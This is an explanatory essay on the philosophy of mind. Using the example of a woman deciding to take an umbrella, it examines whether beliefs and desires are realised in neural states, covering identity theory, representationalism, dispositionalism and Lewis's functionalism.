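# Whether beliefs and desires are realised in neural activity

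## What it means to say that the brain realises a belief

Beliefs and desires are mental states that are about something. Philosophers call such states intentional, a term that covers much more than intentions to act. For example, Ana takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. Her belief and desire explain her action only together, since if she liked getting wet, she would leave the umbrella at home despite having the same belief. In *Materialism, Then and Now*, Godfrey-Smith (2020) treats this interplay of belief and desire in guiding action as the core of the mind.

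A physiologist could also, in principle, trace the nerve signals that close Ana's hand around the handle without mentioning rain. Philosophers disagree about how this account fits with the one that cites her belief. Her belief may be identical to a state of her brain, or it may be a pattern in what she is disposed to do, or something that no physical description would include.

### Belief, desire and content

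"Ana believes that it will rain" describes Ana's attitude (belief) towards a proposition (that it will rain). A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "it will rain" and "va a llover" express the same one. Believing, wanting, hoping and doubting are therefore called *propositional attitudes*. People can have different attitudes towards the same proposition, as when Ana's neighbour fears that it will rain and a farmer hopes that it will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers take belief to be an attitude of this kind. The proposition is the *content* of the state, which a belief represents as being so and a desire represents as something to bring about. If some physical state carries that content, as ink carries the meaning of a sentence, that state is its *vehicle*.

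Belief and desire fail in different ways. If the sky clears, Ana's belief was false. If her umbrella blows inside out and she gets soaked, her desire to stay dry is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and she can go on wanting to be dry. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief has to fit the world, whereas the world has to fit a desire.

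Suppose that Ana read the forecast last night and fell asleep. At three in the morning she is not thinking about rain, yet she still believes that it will rain. Such a belief is *standing*. It becomes *occurrent* when she stops at the door and thinks of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief compares this to a runner, Corina, who "runs a six-minute mile" even while she is asleep. The activity of thinking about rain cannot be what realises Ana's belief while she sleeps, because no such activity is happening. If the belief is in her brain at all, it has to be something that lasts through the night, such as a stored trace or a readiness to respond. A recording of her neural activity at that moment might miss it.

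Aboutness, the subject here, is a different puzzle from conscious feeling. *The Five Marks of the Mental* (Pernu, 2017) argues that there are several mind-body problems, and that aboutness and consciousness each raise their own. The puzzle of feeling is why it feels like something to Ana when cold rain runs down her neck. The puzzle of aboutness is how any state of Ana can be about tomorrow's rain, which is outside her, has not happened and may never happen. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought that this directedness distinguishes the mental from everything physical. The two puzzles may be connected, since some philosophers hold that conscious thoughts have a feel of their own, though most, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have written as if beliefs and desires had none. But Ana still has her belief about rain when she is asleep and presumably feels nothing about it,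 so an argument that feelings are immaterial does not by itself show that her belief is.

### Supervenience, realisation and identity

Of the relations that philosophers have proposed between mental and physical states, *supervenience* is one of the more modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines it as follows: A-properties supervene on B-properties if and only if no two things can differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. If a forger copied El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment, her copy would have to have the same colours in the same places, so the arrangement of colours supervenes on the microphysical make-up of the canvas. Price and authorship do not, because the copy could have a different price and would have a different painter. Applied to Ana, supervenience means that nobody could be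 physically just like her and fail to believe that it will rain. But if a belief's being about rain depends on history and surroundings, as authorship does, then "physically just like her" has to cover more than the state of her brain.

The strength of the claim that minds cannot differ unless brains do depends on what "cannot" means. Under the Wiedemann-Franz law of physics, metals cannot differ in how well they conduct electricity without differing in how well they conduct heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supervenience notes that a follower of Descartes can agree that a law of nature links minds and brains in this way, and that almost everyone does. Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, need a stronger "cannot" that does not depend on an extra law linking minds to brains.

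A state *realises* a belief if it fills the belief's role, which means having the kinds of causes and effects that make up that role. *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a box marked "amplifier" in a circuit diagram, which either a valve or a transistor can fill. Roughly, the role of Ana's belief is to be caused by forecasts and dark clouds, and to cause her to expect wet pavements and, given what she wants, to take her umbrella. Her brain realises the belief if some neural state fills that role.

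Realisation requires more than supervenience. Everything is identical with itself, so two objects cannot differ in self-identity at all, and trivially cannot do so without also differing in whether they are antiques. Self-identity therefore supervenes on being an antique, but being an antique does not fill any role associated with self-identity. The definition of realisation also does not require the filler to be physical. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, a dualist, denied that neural states fill all the mental roles.

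*Token identity* is the claim that each particular mental state is some particular physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the difference between types and tokens with the string 1 1 2, which contains two types of numeral and three tokens. Similarly, if Ana and her neighbour both believe that it will rain, there is one type of belief and two tokens of it. U. T. Place, who helped to start the modern identity theory in the 1950s, used the example "This table is an old packing case", though he preferred to speak of constitution rather than identity. The table is the packing case, even though being a table is not the same as being a packing case.

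Someone can accept that a brain state realises a belief and still doubt that the two are identical. Glass and biscuits are both brittle, but different physical properties make them so. If brittleness is the state of having some property that explains why a thing breaks easily, then the molecular structure of the glass realises its brittleness without being the same property.

Token identity leaves much open about how the mental depends on the physical. Two packing cases may be exactly alike, yet only one may be a table, because somebody eats off it. Likewise, if Ana's belief about rain is a certain state of her brain, it doesn't follow that an exactly similar state in another person's brain would also be a belief about rain. Donald Davidson held that each mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect the two kinds. Van Gelder (1998), in *Monism, Dualism, Pluralism*, explains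 that Davidson brought supervenience into the debate because token identity seemed too weak to capture how far the mental depends on the physical.

*Type identity* is the strongest claim, that a kind of mental state is a kind of neural state. The usual comparison is with lightning, because lightning in general, not just one particular flash, is an electric discharge. In Ana's case, believing that it will rain would be the same thing as being in a neural state of kind N, so people would believe it if and only if they were in a state of that kind. Type identity implies token identity, but the packing case shows that token identity does not imply type identity.

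However, a reductionist does not need a single identity that covers every case. Temperature in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid it is something slightly different, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Philosophers of science still count the reduction of temperature as a textbook case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on multiple realizability notes. So one might identify the belief about rain with a single kind of neural state in human beings only, and allow that it may be a different kind of state in octopuses or Martians.

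### Being physical and having a matching neural state

Whether Ana's belief about rain is wholly physical, or something over and above the physical, is a different question from whether one neural state is her belief. The belief could be wholly physical without being any one neural state. So someone who doubts that neuroscientists will ever find it in Ana's head need not conclude that it isn't physical, and a materialist need not conclude that it must be in there somewhere.

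Place held that sensations are brain processes. The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong extended the theory to beliefs and desires, which he identified with states of the brain, and Place's ally J. J. C. Smart came to agree. Place did not, because he thought that statements about belief come down to statements about what a person would do in various circumstances. He compared beliefs and desires to the horsepower of a car. A car's horsepower depends on its engine and has nothing immaterial about it, but a mechanic who strips the engine will not find a part that is the horsepower. In the same way, Ana's brain could explain everything she does about the rain without containing any single state that corresponds to this belief alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on identity theory, Place saw his disagreement with Armstrong as less about the neural basis of mental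 states than about what a disposition is.

A philosopher may also accept that some neural state is Ana's belief but hold that being about rain is a further, non-physical property of that state.

Physicalists disagree about what "over and above" means. Some say that if the property of believing that it will rain is not identical with a physical property, it is an addition to the physical world. Others reply that it can be distinct without being an addition. In Saul Kripke's image, once God has fixed the underlying facts, God has no further work to do. Peter van Inwagen, writing about parts and wholes, complained that people who use the phrase never explain it. A workable standard is that Ana's belief is wholly physical if the physical facts are enough for it, with no extra law needed to add the mental ones. This standard is generous, and a reductionist will object that it admits properties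 with nothing left to cause, since the brain state already accounts for the movement of Ana's hand.

### The main positions

The positions sort themselves by how they answer the two questions.

| Position | Is Ana's belief wholly physical? | Is there a neural state that is her belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive physicalism | Yes | Yes, and of the same kind in everyone who shares the belief, or at least in everyone with a similar brain |
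| Soft materialism | Yes | Often yes for Ana on this occasion, but no one kind of state across believers |
| Dispositionalism and interpretationism | It can be | None needed |
| Eliminativism | There is no belief, only physical states | No |
| Property dualism about content | No | There can be |
| Substance dualism | No | No, though brain states may accompany it |

*Nonreductive physicalism* is the usual name for what is loosely called "soft materialism". Its defenders hold that every belief is realised by something physical, but that Ana's brain and her neighbour's may realise the same belief in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on multiple realizability describes it as probably still the most popular answer to the mind-body problem in Anglo-American philosophy.

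Dispositionalists hold that to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to act, think and feel as someone who believes it would. Interpretationists hold that it is to behave in a way that other people make best sense of by attributing the belief. To illustrate what these views share, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves in every way like a normal human being. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs about filing deadlines before anyone knows what is in his head, and on both views what is in his head matters only so far as it supports his pattern of behaviour and dispositions. Neither view proves physicalism. A dispositionalist who counts private surprise and silent inner speech among the dispositions has explained belief through other mental states and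 left open whether those are physical. Interpretationists who keep to observable behaviour have a better claim to be physicalists. Owens (2014), who defends a version of dispositionalism, openly opposes identifying mental states with brain states, and thinks that doing so repeats Descartes's error of treating the mind as a causal system.

Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland think belief is part of a folk theory of the mind that neuroscience will replace, just as chemists abandoned the theory of phlogiston. People might still talk about beliefs, as they still talk about the sun going down, but strictly speaking, nobody would have any.

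Substance dualists hold that the mind is a thing distinct from the body. Property dualists hold that only physical things exist but that some of them have non-physical properties. They usually mean the feel of experience, but in the version relevant to Ana, the non-physical property is a belief's having content.

All these positions treat a belief as a single sort of thing, which van Gelder thinks is a mistake. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, he takes believing to include a brain state, a set of dispositions and a commitment. If Ana tells her neighbour that it will rain and the neighbour challenges her, she owes a reason. Like a mortgage, this commitment exists because people treat one another in certain ways. It is not made of matter, and it would vanish if the practice stopped. Pains involve no such commitments, so on van Gelder's view they may relate to the brain quite differently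 from beliefs.

A drawback of the proposal is that a dog that expects a walk gives no reasons, so it would have beliefs only in a reduced sense. The proposal is also less of a threat to physicalism than it seems. A world that matched this one in every physical detail, including every challenge and reply, would presumably contain the same mortgages and the same commitments about rain. Van Gelder denies that commitments are identical with physical things, reducible to them, realised by them or in causal interaction with them. But he grants that they ultimately depend on the physical, and his view allows that Ana's brain plays a part in getting her to pick up the umbrella.

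## Beliefs as representations stored in the brain

Representationalists hold that Ana's brain gets her hand to the umbrella by containing something that represents rain. On their view, Ana believes that it will rain because she has a representation with that content, and it plays a belief-like role in her thinking, which means she can draw on it to work out what else is true and how to get what she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of this view.

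Neither condition is enough alone. A novelist may represent a downpour in great detail without expecting to get wet. Someone who carries an umbrella every day out of habit may act as if he expects rain, but a representationalist will say he has no belief about rain if nothing in his head represents it. The view is compatible with dualism, since the representations could be in an immaterial mind. But its best-known defenders compare these representations to the data in a computer, which are physical states.

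### The language of thought and the belief box

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that the representations are sentences in an inner code, the *language of thought*. He held that all humans are born with the same code, though other philosophers tie it more closely to the language a person has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief explains the idea with a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer forms a sentence in machine code that records the value. If column B is set to twice column A, the computer then forms another sentence, which puts 8 in cell B1. It doesn't need to understand arithmetic, because the rule works on the physical form of the code.

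Philosophers often say that a believer has such a sentence in her "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, trace the metaphor to Stephen Schiffer and Fodor. They say it only marks the difference between an attitude and its content, and complain that people misread it as a claim about where beliefs are. Ana can have the sentence IT WILL RAIN in her belief box while a farmer has it in his desire box. They represent the same thing, but their minds use the representation differently.

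On this account, Ana's umbrella trip goes roughly as follows. When she reads the forecast at night, her brain forms and stores a token of IT WILL RAIN. While she sleeps, that token is her standing belief, much as a file stays on a disk when nobody has it open. In the morning, a grey sky brings it into working memory, and the belief becomes occurrent. Her belief box also contains IF IT WILL RAIN, I WILL STAY DRY ONLY IF I TAKE THE UMBRELLA. A process that responds to the shape of these two sentences, and would treat any pair of that shape the same way, produces I WILL STAY DRY ONLY IF I TAKE THE UMBRELLA. Her desire box contains I STAY DRY. Another process matches this desire with the belief about how to fulfil it and sends a command to her arm.

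Every step is a physical event that depends on physical form, yet the steps also make sense as reasoning. A physiologist who traces Ana's nerve signals and a neighbour who says she expects rain would be describing the same chain of events. Explaining why a token in her head means rain rather than snow requires a separate theory.

### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor's two best-known arguments for an inner language start from what people are able to think. The argument from productivity goes like this:

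1. People can believe indefinitely many things, including things that nobody has ever suggested to them, such as that river bottoms are not usually made of blue beads.
2. If representations had no parts, each new belief would need an entirely new state, which owed nothing to the representations a person already had.
3. If representations consist of reusable parts, a finite stock of parts is enough for indefinitely many of them.
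4. So representations probably consist of reusable parts.

The argument from systematicity concerns the way that abilities to think come in groups:

1. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can normally also think that the mouse sees the tiger.
2. If the two thoughts had no parts in common, this would be a coincidence.
3. If they consist of the same parts in different arrangements, whoever can form one thought has all the parts needed for the other.
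4. So thoughts probably consist of parts that can change places.

Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so a better explanation would undermine them. They also don't show that thought uses an inner language. Fodor, however, noted that public languages are productive and systematic too, and concluded that thought must have the structure of a language. But maps also have these features. Map symbols that can show a river north of a mountain can normally also show the mountain north of the river. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favour a language-like code, but they call the debates over these two arguments "well-worn" and put more weight on psychological experiments.

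### Sentences, maps and networks

Suppose the forecast was more exact, and Ana believes that a band of rain lies 20 kilometres west of the town. If she thinks in sentences, she stores something like THE RAIN IS 20 KM WEST OF TOWN. If she thinks in maps, she has an inner map with a mark for the rain to the left of a mark for the town, at the right distance. A third possibility comes from *connectionism*, which holds that thinking consists of activation flowing through a network of simple units whose connections vary in strength. No single unit has to stand for the rain or the town. Ana's belief would be stored in the strengths of many connections, which could also store much else that she knows.

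A new bulletin puts the rain further north. If Ana thinks in sentences, replacing one sentence leaves the others unchanged, so she may go on believing that the rain will reach the station by noon until she infers that it won't. If she thinks in maps, moving the mark for the rain changes its distance and direction from the station, the river and her cousin's farm all at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts this as a possible advantage for maps, since people do not seem to make many small inferences whenever they change their minds. In a network, learning the new position alters connections that other beliefs also depend on, so those beliefs may shift too, whether they follow logically from the new position or have nothing to do with it.

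Conflicting beliefs are easiest to explain if beliefs are stored as sentences. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Three sentences expressing these beliefs can stay in a belief box for years if no inference brings them together. No single map can show all three, so a defender of maps has to say that Lewis had several and explain how he switched between them. A network need not contain separate items that could contradict one another. Its answers would probably depend on the question, with a cue about the street producing one direction and a cue about the railway producing another.

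Sentences also make it easy to be vague. Ana can believe that it will rain somewhere in the county without believing anything about where, but a map-maker has to mark a particular place.

A brain may well use more than one format. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend representationalism but think that modelling beliefs on sentences distorts it. A person who recognises a friend's face has information that no description captures, since any description would fit many other people. People also know what rosemary smells like and how their own language sounds, and can infer from an accent that a speaker is foreign. However, the more formats a representationalist allows, the harder it is to say what it is to have a representation with a particular content. Ana's map shows whether the rain is closer to the station than to the farm, but has no separate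 item for that belief. In a network, there may be no separate item for any of her beliefs.

### Schwitzgebel's three problems

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, argues against what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, which he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, breaks it down into four theses:

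- *Presence:* in standard cases, anyone who believes that P has a representation with the content P.
- *Discreteness:* apart from rare or brief exceptions, a representation is either there or not.
- *Kinematics:* rational actions come about because beliefs and desires interact causally, in virtue of their specific contents.
- *Specificity:* on each occasion particular stored representations do this work, and closely related ones do not.

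Against this view, Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises three problems, which he names Tacit Belief, Causal Specification and Indiscrete Belief.

**Tacit belief.** Few people have ever considered whether zebras wear overcoats, to use Daniel Dennett's example, but nearly everyone would deny it at once. Such beliefs can also guide action. Ana relies on her umbrella not dissolving in the rain, though she has probably never thought about it. Representationalists therefore distinguish *core* beliefs, which people store, from *tacit* beliefs, which people can quickly derive from the core ones.

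Schwitzgebel thinks that this distinction creates more problems than it solves. His example is Cynthia, who has a few bottles of beer in her fridge. She seems to believe that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Even leaving these aside, her beliefs about the beer can vary by location, price, brand, container and so on. Nine variables with ten values each give a billion beliefs. If she stored 1 per cent of them, she would have ten million representations about a few bottles of beer. So nearly all her beliefs must be tacit, and Presence holds only in rare cases, although it was supposed to describe the standard ones.

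A representationalist could say instead that people believe whatever they can quickly derive from what they store, but this gives them too many beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can soon work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Before doing the sum, though, most people have no belief about the matter and are only ready to form one. Schwitzgebel adds that since everything follows from a contradiction, a person with conflicting representations would arguably believe everything on this view. That objection is weaker, because few people would quickly infer unrelated conclusions from a contradiction, even though those conclusions follow logically.

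He also argues that nothing in cognitive science supports a sharp division between stored and derived beliefs, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for one. Cynthia might store that there is beer in the fridge and, because she knows the brand, derive that there is Lucky Lager in it, or she might store that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge and derive that there is beer.

**Causal specification.** When Ana reaches for her umbrella, she believes that it will rain, that it will rain this morning, that it will probably rain before lunch, and that the pavements will soon be wet. If Kinematics and Specificity are true, there is a fact about exactly which of these representations made her reach for it. If it was the one about this morning, a neighbour who says "she took it because she thinks it will rain" has apparently named the wrong cause. Schwitzgebel finds this absurd, and compares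 it to insisting that a single precise sentence states the cause of the First World War.

The absurdity is less clear than he suggests, since the neighbour could be roughly right even if a more exact explanation existed. A representationalist could also say that Ana has one detailed map of the day's weather, from which all these beliefs derive. But she could hardly use the whole map at once, so we would still have to ask which part of it led her to act.

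Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, writes that in college he knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Over the years he became unable to recall it, then recognised it less and less reliably, and finally forgot it altogether. He sees no precise moment at which he lost the belief, although Discreteness seems to require one.

He also describes a man who sincerely argues that women and men are intellectually equal but is surprised when a woman makes an intelligent comment. A single degree of confidence would not describe this man, because he speaks with full confidence but reacts as if he had none. So even if a view like Fodor's allows for degrees of belief, as Rowbottom (2021) argues in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, this case needs a different answer.

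### The reply from cognitive science

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wrote before Schwitzgebel set out the three problems under these names, but they answer earlier versions of his objections about tacit and in-between belief. They defend *psychofunctionalism*, the view that we learn from science rather than from common sense which causal role makes a representation a belief.

They explain the fading surname by distinguishing between storing a representation and having access to it. The representation may stay intact while fewer and fewer prompts retrieve it, so access comes in degrees even though the representation is either stored or not. They explain people whose reactions clash with their words by proposing that memory has separate stores, or *fragments*. A person may keep an egalitarian belief in one fragment, which he uses in speech and planning, and a contrary belief in another, which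 drives his quick reactions.

Moore and Botterill apply similar explanations to Ben, who reads in an email that a bridge on his route to work is closed but drives towards it the next morning. He may have failed to access his new belief while half asleep and fallen back on habit. This explanation is more informative than saying that Ben half believes the bridge is closed, because it suggests what would change his behaviour, such as a reminder at breakfast.

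Forgetting is still awkward for the view that beliefs are stored representations. Ludwig's lecture slides on Schwitzgebel's chapter, *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, report Schwitzgebel's answer that unless people never lose a representation, each one must disappear at some moment. It is also odd to insist that a man still believes a name because a trace of it survives, if he can hardly ever recall it and sincerely says he doesn't know it. A representationalist can accept both consequences, but only by giving up everyday judgments about who believes what. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do give them up, and grant that any empirically respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions".

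Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat tacit belief as a matter for experiment. Other things being equal, retrieving a stored belief should take less time than inferring a new one. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, should confirm the first more quickly. They admit that speed alone proves little, because remembering an old password may take longer than judging that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate such differences from the time it takes to understand the words. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also hold that people literally believe only what they have stored, which has the awkward consequence that most people do not literally believe that elephants go without pyjamas until someone brings it up.

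Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not directly answer the problem of causal specification, but they cite an experiment that bears on it. In 1956 the psychologist Jerome Bruner and his colleagues had people sort playing cards. Those who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those who had to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that someone with the negative instruction sees a spade as a spade, and then has to translate this into NON-DIAMOND AND NON-HEART. People therefore acted differently depending on which of two equivalent representations they used, as we would expect if Specificity were true. However, the experimenters had just given the participants the wording. Ana was given no wording at her door, so the result does not show that one exact representation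 of the rain made her act.

In a 2012 experiment, Carlo Reverberi and his colleagues tested unconscious inference. Participants saw a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a 3 that they could not consciously see. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but an unseen 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. If the sentence had only linked the two digits in people's minds, one might expect the effect to work in both directions. The one-way effect fits a process that responds to the form "if P then Q", like the one Fodor's account needs for Ana's reasoning about her umbrella. But here too, the participants had just read the sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people store beliefs for years.

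Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on research into *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort that people feel when their beliefs clash. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants do a dull task that involved turning knobs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell people waiting for their turn that it had been fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but lying for $1 clashed with participants' belief that they were decent people, so they removed the clash by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

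Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are concrete states that have causal powers and change according to laws common sense would not predict. The result challenges anyone who only describes patterns of behaviour without explaining them. But the experimenters measured ratings, which do not reveal the format of the underlying states, and states structured as maps or networks might produce the same change.

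Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's argument from the sleeper effect is less convincing. People who reject a claim because of its source may come to believe it more strongly once they no longer connect it with that source. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask how a disposition could grow stronger when nobody exercises it. But a rubber band left in a drawer becomes more brittle although nobody stretches it, because the rubber changes. The sleeper effect suggests that something in the brain changes in a similar way, which a dispositionalist can accept.

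Schwitzgebel's general answer is that a representation and a belief are different things. He compares belief to extraversion. Some internal structure helps to explain why extraverts enjoy parties, but nobody thinks that being extraverted consists in having an inner switch set to "E". Even if everyone who believes that it will rain had a representation of rain, he would still define the belief by the pattern of action, feeling and thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations best explain that pattern, then the representations are the beliefs. More experiments could show how often people rely on stored representations, but would not by themselves settle whether the word "belief" should refer to the representation or the pattern.

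Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also do not expect neuroscientists to find a kind of neural state shared by everyone who believes it will rain. They call the programme of reducing a belief to a brain area or a neural kind "totally dead". When they say that people store beliefs, they mean it in the sense that a computer stores data. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that even one person may have several copies of the same belief, each with its own associations, if memory is fragmented. Ana could then have one representation of the coming rain that she uses when she talks to her neighbour and another that makes her reach for the umbrella, and she could lose one while keeping the other.

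## Beliefs as causal roles that neural states fill

Functionalists say what a state has to do to count as Ana's belief that it will rain, and leave neuroscientists to find out which states do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that, on this view, something is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in the system it belongs to, not its internal make-up. Functionalism is compatible with representationalism, which describes what Ana has in her head when she holds that belief, and Fodor held both views.

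The sight of dark clouds causes Ana to believe that it will rain, and the belief, together with her desire to stay dry, makes her take her umbrella. This is only part of the belief's role. She can also infer that it will rain, as when she hears that the match is off and works out why. If her neighbour asks about the weather and she wants to answer honestly, the belief makes her say that it will rain.

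Since what fills a role need not be physical, a dualist who thinks minds move bodies can be a functionalist. But functionalism has appealed mostly to materialists, many of whom think only physical states are at all likely to fill such a role.

### The circle in behaviourist definitions

Before functionalism, behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle tried to define mental states by behaviour alone. They might have said that Ana believes it will rain if she is disposed to take an umbrella. But people who like getting wet may expect rain and still leave their umbrellas at home. A behaviourist could allow for them by saying that believers take umbrellas *if they want to stay dry*, but then the definition of belief mentions a desire. If the behaviourist defines wanting to stay dry as being disposed to take an umbrella *if one believes that it will rain*, each definition depends on the other.

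Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised this objection in the 1950s. Godfrey-Smith quotes Geach's complaint about Ryle's example of a gardener who behaves as if he expects rain, which is that Ryle assumed the gardener was not a disgruntled servant who wanted the garden ruined. Geach also imagined Samuel Johnson doing penance in the market place at Uttoxeter by standing bareheaded until a shower came. Nobody could have told from this that Johnson expected rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

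Armstrong tried to improve on behaviourism by defining a mental state as an inner state apt to cause a certain sort of behaviour. Godfrey-Smith argues that the objection to behaviourism also defeats this definition, because a belief has no typical behaviour of its own. Two people may both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland, yet give different answers in a quiz with a million-dollar prize, because one suspects a trick or fears that the money would corrupt her.

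Frank Ramsey described in 1926 how beliefs and desires combine to produce action. In his model, which he considered only an approximation, people do whatever has the best expected result, given how likely they think each outcome is and how much they care about it. Suppose getting soaked would be five times as bad for Ana as carrying an umbrella all day. She will take the umbrella if she thinks the chance of rain is more than one in five. Her neighbour, who minds getting soaked only twice as much as carrying an umbrella, will take one only if he thinks the chance is more than one in two. If both put the chance at 30 per cent, only Ana takes an umbrella. Godfrey-Smith suggests that a degree of belief is at most a function, in the mathematical sense, from the rest of a person's psychology to what that person is disposed to do.

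### Defining belief and desire together

The philosopher David Lewis defined belief and desire without circularity, using a technique from another of Ramsey's papers. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) introduces the technique with a story about a detective who explains a murder to the guests in a country house. He tells them that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they can follow the story because they understand that X, Y and Z are whichever three people did these things. If they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

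The same can be done with a small theory about umbrellas:

1. Dark clouds tend to cause the belief that it will rain.
2. Being cold and wet tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry together tend to cause people who are going out to take an umbrella.

To apply the technique, join the three sentences with "and", and put *x* wherever the theory mentions the belief and *y* wherever it mentions the desire. Then add "there is an *x* and there is a *y* such that" at the front, which logicians write as ∃x ∃y:

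∃x ∃y (dark clouds tend to cause x, and being cold and wet tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause people who are going out to take an umbrella)

This is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. It is true if there are two states with these causes and effects, but it does not describe them as a belief and a desire. Everything the original theory implied about clouds and umbrellas still follows from it. The belief that it will rain is then defined as the *x*, and the desire to stay dry as the *y*, in the one pair of states that makes the sentence true. Ana believes that it will rain if she is in state *x*.

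The definition of the belief still refers to a second state, but it picks out that state by its causes and effects, without using the word "desire". Simultaneous equations work the same way. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 2 gives the value of x alone, but together they give x = 6 and y = 4. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, also use an umbrella example to explain how functionalists avoid the circle. They complain that recent philosophers of physics who borrow from functionalism neglect the idea of defining several terms at once.

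Behaviourists could not use this solution, because they did not accept that there were inner states for *x* and *y* to stand for. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), Lewis points out that they could define one mental state in terms of another only if they could order all the states and define each in terms of earlier ones. Belief and desire cannot be ordered this way.

Three sentences are too few for a definition. The belief that the sky is dark would also fit *x*, since dark clouds cause it and people who want to stay dry may take an umbrella because of it. More sentences, about forecasts, inferences and honest answers, would rule it out. Lewis proposes collecting all the platitudes about how mental states relate to stimuli, behaviour and one another. He requires only that most of them be true, so that one false platitude wouldn't mean that people have no beliefs. If no states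 came close to fitting, the word "belief" would name nothing, as eliminativists think. In 1972 Lewis thought it would also name nothing if two sets of states fitted equally well, but in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he preferred to say that it would be ambiguous.

There are also too many beliefs for a full theory to have a name for each. Lewis therefore treats believing as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The theory would then contain general sentences such as: for any propositions *p* and *q*, if someone believes that *p*, believes that if *p* then a certain act will bring it about that *q*, and desires that *q*, they tend to do that act. The variables in the Ramsey sentence would stand for the relations of believing and desiring.

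One might object that the definition still mentions the mind, because "taking an umbrella" describes an intentional action. Lewis answers a similar worry about kicking a ball to a team-mate. An observer can say that a leg moved in a way that would have brought a suitable ball within reach of a team-mate some distance away, had both been there. The same description would be equally true of a mindless machine. Similarly, an observer can say that Ana's hand moved in a way that would lift an umbrella if one were in front of her.

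### From the role to the brain

Once the word "belief" has a definition of this kind, neuroscientists could discover what beliefs are. If R is the role of Ana's belief, Lewis's argument goes as follows:

- The belief that it will rain is the state that fills role R (by definition).
- Neural state N is the state that fills role R (by neuroscience).
- Therefore, the belief that it will rain is neural state N.

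Earlier identity theorists, such as Place and Smart, had recommended identifying mental states with brain states because this made for a simpler theory. Lewis thinks that anyone who accepts the two premises must also accept the identity, just as the guests must conclude that X is Plum once they know what Plum did.

He first gave a version of the argument, about experiences rather than beliefs, in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, where he compares it to finding out how a bicycle lock works. A combination lock is unlocked when it is in the state that setting the right combination typically causes, and that typically lets the lock open when someone pulls it gently. Taking the lock apart reveals a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So for locks of this kind, being unlocked is having the slots lined up.

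However, nobody has yet found state N. Lewis admitted in 1966 that scientists were far from showing that neural states fill the roles of experiences. He relied instead on the general claim that physical events never need a non-physical explanation. Since experiences typically cause bodily movements, he concluded that experiences must be physical. He knew of no physical states other than neural ones that could fill their roles.

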